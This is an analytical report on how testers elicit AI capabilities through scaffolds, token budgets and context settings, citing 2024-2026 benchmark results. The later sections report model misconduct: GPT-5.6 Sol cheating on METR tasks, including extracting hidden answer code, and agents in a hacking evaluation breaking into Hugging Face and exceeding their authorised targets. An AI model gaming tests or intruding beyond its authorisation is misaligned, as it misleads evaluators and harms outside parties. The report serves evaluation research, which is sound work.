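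The American case is the most useful guide to how many experienced people were needed. One experienced tester in charge and a set of public benchmarks were enough to produce a respectable test within about six months, and security experts from other agencies helped with the next test, of o1, in December. Published sources don't list the rest of the team, so it may have included safety researchers besides Christiano. The comparison between the two institutes would have been cleaner if they had exchanged tasks when they tested o1, since each could then have tried to beat the other's score with its own agent.

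## Does eliciting capabilities still take scarce skill in 2025 and 2026?

The American and British institutes used a simple ReAct agent when they tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, around when better scaffolds made the most difference. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked how the strongest model of the day performs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bugs in real programs, with a minimal ReAct scaffold and with the best scaffold built outside the institute. In late 2024 the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%, but the gap has since shown signs of narrowing.

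Before that, a new model in the minimal scaffold did not match the previous generation's best agent. A tester using only a minimal scaffold could therefore have reported less ability than the public had already reached. That risk now seems smaller, but the institute can't tell why. Newer models may need less help, the benchmark may have little room left for improvement, or developers may not yet have adapted their scaffolds to the newest models.

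### Simple scaffolds catch up

A tester's choice of published scaffold mattered with the models of 2024. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, collects reported scores for GPT-4o on software bugs that range from 23.2% in one scaffold to 38.8% in another. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five leading open-source agents, all using GPT-4o, on 300 bugs. Of these, 184 were fixed by at least one agent, but only 52 by all five. The best agent fixed 147. It may have missed some of the other 37 through bad luck, since running one agent five times would also fix more bugs than running it once. Still, a tester who chose the worst agent would have missed 82 of the 184.

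Newer models get good results with very little scaffolding. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold, scored 52.8% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. Developers still report higher scores than outsiders get with open-source scaffolds, usually by two to four points. The difference was about seven points for versions of GPT-5, though the developer and the outsiders may have used different versions or settings.

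Software can also do some of the work of building scaffolds. *Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a system that started with a command-line-only agent, monitored its runs and revised the scaffold automatically. The resulting agent scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Long-term memory added 5.6 points and better tools added 3.3, but the new standing prompt on its own lowered the score by 2.3. The finished scaffold also worked with models from four families. If these results hold more widely, the most easily copied parts of a scaffold contribute the most, and clever wording contributes less than people thought in 2023. But 71.9% is no better than mini-swe-agent's best score, so the automation may only have recovered what a minimal scaffold already gets from a good model.

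In February 2026, METR tested whether commercial coding agents did better than its own general-purpose scaffolds. It measured each agent's time horizon, which is the length of task the agent can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. METR compared Anthropic's Claude Code with plain ReAct using Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with Triframe using GPT-5. In Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice, several others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. METR first developed Triframe for o1-preview, which had done very badly in METR's standard scaffold.

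The commercial agents had no clear advantage over METR's scaffolds. When METR repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Anthropic and OpenAI had optimised their agents for their own models, with much more elaborate prompts, while METR had not tuned its scaffolds for either company's models.

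This is decent evidence that a team with a simple scaffold no longer loses much performance, at least on METR's tasks. The comparison was slightly unfair to the commercial agents, because people normally use them interactively. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although there was no user to reply. METR also had to read transcripts to find that its scoring code had rejected some correct answers because of stray spaces and line breaks. The choice between simple scaffolds may still matter, since preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

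### Tokens instead of skill

The clearest case of money replacing skill comes from tests on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the British institute AISI ran seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, "requiring no specific technical sophistication from the operator". Performance was still rising at the highest budget.

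The operator in that sentence only had to change a number. Other people had already built the range and worked out its 32 steps. The agent also needed a way to keep working after it filled its context window, usually through compaction, which replaces older parts of its history with a summary. Inspect now offers compaction as a ready-made option that a newcomer can switch on.

The extra tokens are also affordable. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports on experiments with the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. At the higher limit, the average attempt cost around $10, and none cost as much as $60. At the average price, ten attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $7,100 per model, less than a month's pay at the highest salary the institute advertised when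 it launched.

A tester who keeps an old token budget can now badly underestimate a model. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the best current models can, with 80% reliability, complete hacking tasks that would take an expert about two hours if they have 2.5 million tokens, and tasks that would take an expert about 14 hours if they have 50 million. AISI had allowed 2.5 million tokens in the CTF experiment described at the beginning. Larger budgets also make progress look faster, because newer models make better use of the extra tokens.

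More inference compute raises scores much more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran models on seven benchmarks with larger budgets, compaction and repeated chances to submit an answer. They deliberately kept these methods simple and used them the same way for every model. Raising the budget from the usual published level to a much higher one added about 12 percentage points on FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, and about the same on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems. The gain was between 0.3 and 1.3 points on a medical benchmark and two programming benchmarks. People already tested the programming benchmarks with large budgets, so the published scores probably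 included most of the benefit.

Someone still has to decide what the model may do with its budget. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, repeated submissions on Humanity's Last Exam added 25.2 points if the model learned after each one whether it was right, and 9.3 if it did not. The relevant figure depends on the threat model. A hacker's agent usually finds out at once whether it has got in, while an agent advising someone on a scientific question may never find out whether its answer was correct. A tester who has thought about the threat can choose sensibly between the two conditions without any special intuition about models.

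Testers also choose between one long attempt and several shorter ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) follows four agent systems from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. All four kept improving, but with diminishing returns, and beyond a certain point starting a new independent session gained more than extending an old one. Testers can find that point by plotting the results.

Plotting results against token budget gives testers a partial sign of when to stop, which they lacked in 2023. If the score is still rising when the tokens run out, the model can do more than the test shows. AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a larger budget still brings harder tasks within reach. This rule is easier to follow than declaring that no other team could do much better. But a flat curve can mislead, because something in the scaffold may be holding the model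 back.

### When the set-up still decides the score

That happened on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules a model has to work out for itself. The nonprofit ARC Prize runs it with an intentionally generic scaffold to compare companies' models on equal terms. In July 2026, OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) recounts that its staff looked at some of the attempts and found the cause in the scaffold. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each turn.

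OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products, one for keeping the model's reasoning and one for compaction. On the public set of games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text. In September, the successor model, GPT-6 Astra, showed an even larger difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its results on a set of games that is not fully public, both in the standard scaffold and in an adapter that uses OpenAI's context management.

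| Reasoning effort | Score, standard scaffold | Score, OpenAI adapter | Rounded cost, standard scaffold | Rounded cost, OpenAI adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

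In the standard scaffold, the most expensive run cost nearly twice as much as the best one but scored little more than half as well. The model did better with the adapter and no reasoning effort than it did at maximum effort without the adapter. A tester who spent more to raise the low scores would have wasted the money, because the solution was to change a setting.

This looks like strong evidence that elicitation still takes rare knowledge, though the knowledge stopped being rare once OpenAI published its advice to outside testers, which is to use its newer programming interface, retain the reasoning and turn on compaction. Anyone can follow that advice in an afternoon. The developer's own staff, who knew how they had trained the model, found the problem by reading transcripts. OpenAI adds that it had earlier been surprised by low scores on a public benchmark and had found the same cause,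 a testers' scaffold that discarded the reasoning. OpenAI has an interest in high scores, but the repeated mistake suggests that competent outsiders do miss such settings until somebody tells them.

ARC Prize chose its minimal interface deliberately, because it wants to compare models under the same conditions and believes that a truly general AI should be able to solve the games that way. It now reports both figures. For a government that wants to know the most a model can do, the adapter's score is the better guide. Readers also have to know which test a number came from. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports, including TNW's own, put Astra's 99.9% next to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different scaffolds.

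A more controlled comparison supports the same conclusion. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models from three companies on 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, with three attempts at each question. Each model worked in three scaffolds: ReAct, one that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one that has the model write a full plan before it acts. Starace registered his predictions in advance. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds was only about six percentage points on the harder questions and four on the easier ones.

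Starace expected the most capable models to depend least on the scaffold. This was true of Anthropic's three models on the easier questions, where the gap shrank from 25 points for the weakest model to 3 for the strongest. On the harder questions the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so the strongest model depended on the scaffold most. If this is typical, elicitation remains necessary as models improve, because testers keep giving them harder tasks.

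However, the 28 points do not measure scaffold design alone. The figure excludes runs that failed because of a faulty connection to Anthropic's models, and it falls to 14 if those runs count as wrong answers. The ReAct agent also had a different web tool from the others and no text editor, which may explain some of its disadvantage. Starace turned reasoning off for every model to save money, which may have made a separate planning step more valuable than usual. He is an independent researcher who ran nearly 6,000 attempts using Inspect and a public benchmark. He recommends running at least one alternative scaffold to check whether a score is fragile, which requires more patience than insight.

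Gundlach, Brown and colleagues studied the same question using other researchers' data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on agent benchmarks, usually with both a general-purpose scaffold and one made for the benchmark. In the most extreme cases, switching to the specialised scaffold gave the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. After adjusting for cost and differences between benchmarks, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in accuracy than the choice of model. On the GAIA benchmark, switching to the specialised scaffold helped some models and hurt others.

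These results depend heavily on the baseline, since almost every comparison is with one particular general-purpose scaffold. The specialised scaffolds may also fit their benchmarks too closely to work well elsewhere, and the data cover too short a time to show whether scaffolds are becoming more or less important. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that developers who train a model inside their own scaffold gain an advantage that outsiders can't easily copy. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives figures that fit this idea. Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems. But METR found no advantage from running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code on METR's own tasks, so testers can't assume that a scaffold that helps on one benchmark will help on another.

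Prompts can still make a large difference, particularly when a model has to decide how long to keep trying. In an experiment from June 2026, Opus 4.6 had to learn a hidden judge's taste in poems by submitting samples and seeing their scores. When it was allowed more scores, it used a smaller share of them before stopping. Two changes together roughly doubled its results. The prompt now said that high scores were achievable and gave general advice on searching, and a fresh copy of the model took over whenever the old one tried to finish. For GPT-5.5, a short note that the task was learnable raised the score from 0.13 to 0.41.

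Other ideas that sound just as reasonable worked badly. When the scaffold prevented the model from finishing until it had used 95% of its allowance, the model wasted the remainder on repeated samples. The American institute had used a milder version of this rule in 2024. When the scaffold repeatedly prompted the model to work harder, the model replied that it had already found the best solution, with more than half its allowance left on average. A programmer can write any of these in a few minutes, but could not have known beforehand which would work. The experiment covered one unusual kind of task, so it does not show that models underperform this much in hacking or biology.

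### Cheating and the shortage of hard tasks

Some of the hardest decisions now come after a model has done well on a test. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol before OpenAI released it. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden strategy. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

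| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Two competent testers could therefore have published figures more than 20 times apart from the same transcripts. The lowest figure put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The highest meant it could do nearly seven weeks of a person's full-time work. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement, but concluded from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

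How to score cheating depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do honest software work should count it as failure. Someone worried about what the model could do for a criminal may be more interested in its ability to find a hole in the test, since that is a kind of hacking. METR also thinks that the prompt and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats, so testers can influence how much cheating they have to score. Its staff find suspicious runs with an automatic scanner and review them by hand. A good programmer could learn to do that, but deciding what to conclude when the three methods disagree is harder to teach.

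OpenAI also gave METR a guide for outside assessors on setting up Codex, a less restricted version of the model, and access to the model's unedited reasoning. An outside team in 2023 would have had to work out much of what such a guide explains. But OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication, so sharing know-how this way leaves the tester more dependent on the company.

Tests can also do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a hacking evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI has since tested whether models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Keeping a capable agent contained during a test is mainly a job for security and infrastructure engineers, and it matters more now than it did for GPT-4, which could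 barely follow a complex plan.

Getting too little out of the models is no longer the main problem with the British institute's hacking tests. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, used a simple scaffold and a limit of 2.5 million tokens so that models could be compared over time. AISI acknowledged that this understates what they can do. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute cannot calculate a time horizon. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt.

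Hard tasks, and experts to calibrate them, are in short supply. AISI had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, with few human attempts at any of them. It had timed experts on just over a third of all its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. A security professional can write such tasks and a project manager can organise the timing, but a day-long task takes far more expert time to check than a ten-minute one.

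Models have not taken over the design of tests either. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. METR had asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This suggests that designing a good test still takes judgement that models lack. It does not show how rare that judgement is among people, because METR's researchers set a demanding standard that many human newcomers might also have failed.

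### Why this says little about 2023

Testing was harder when governments began than today's simple scaffolds and large budgets suggest. A government in 2023 could not have made up for inexperienced testers by spending more on each attempt, because extra tokens did little for the early models. AISI says that until late 2025 a larger budget rarely changed the results of hacking tests, because many models lost track of what they were doing, failed to recover from mistakes and could not plan far ahead. In METR's 2024 study of GPT-4, scores had levelled off by 500,000 tokens. Even with 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps in AISI's simulated attack, compared with 9.8 for Opus 4.6.

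Simple scaffolds work today partly because developers have trained their models to use tools and carry on through long tasks. GPT-4o's scores varied widely between scaffolds, so the choice of scaffold still mattered in 2024, when testers had less guidance on it. Britain's AISI published its elicitation protocol in July 2025 and its account of transcript analysis that October, according to its *Science of Evaluations*. The competitor who built a strong hacking agent in 17 hours in 2025 started from two existing agents, neither of which was available in 2023.

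The difficulties of 2026 don't show that testing was hard in 2023. The early models had less ability for a tester to miss, and METR's year of work on scaffolds added only about eight points to GPT-4's score. Some of the worst mistakes of 2026 were also not possible then. For example, changing two settings could triple GPT-5.6 Sol's score because the scaffold had been discarding the model's private reasoning, which GPT-4 didn't have.
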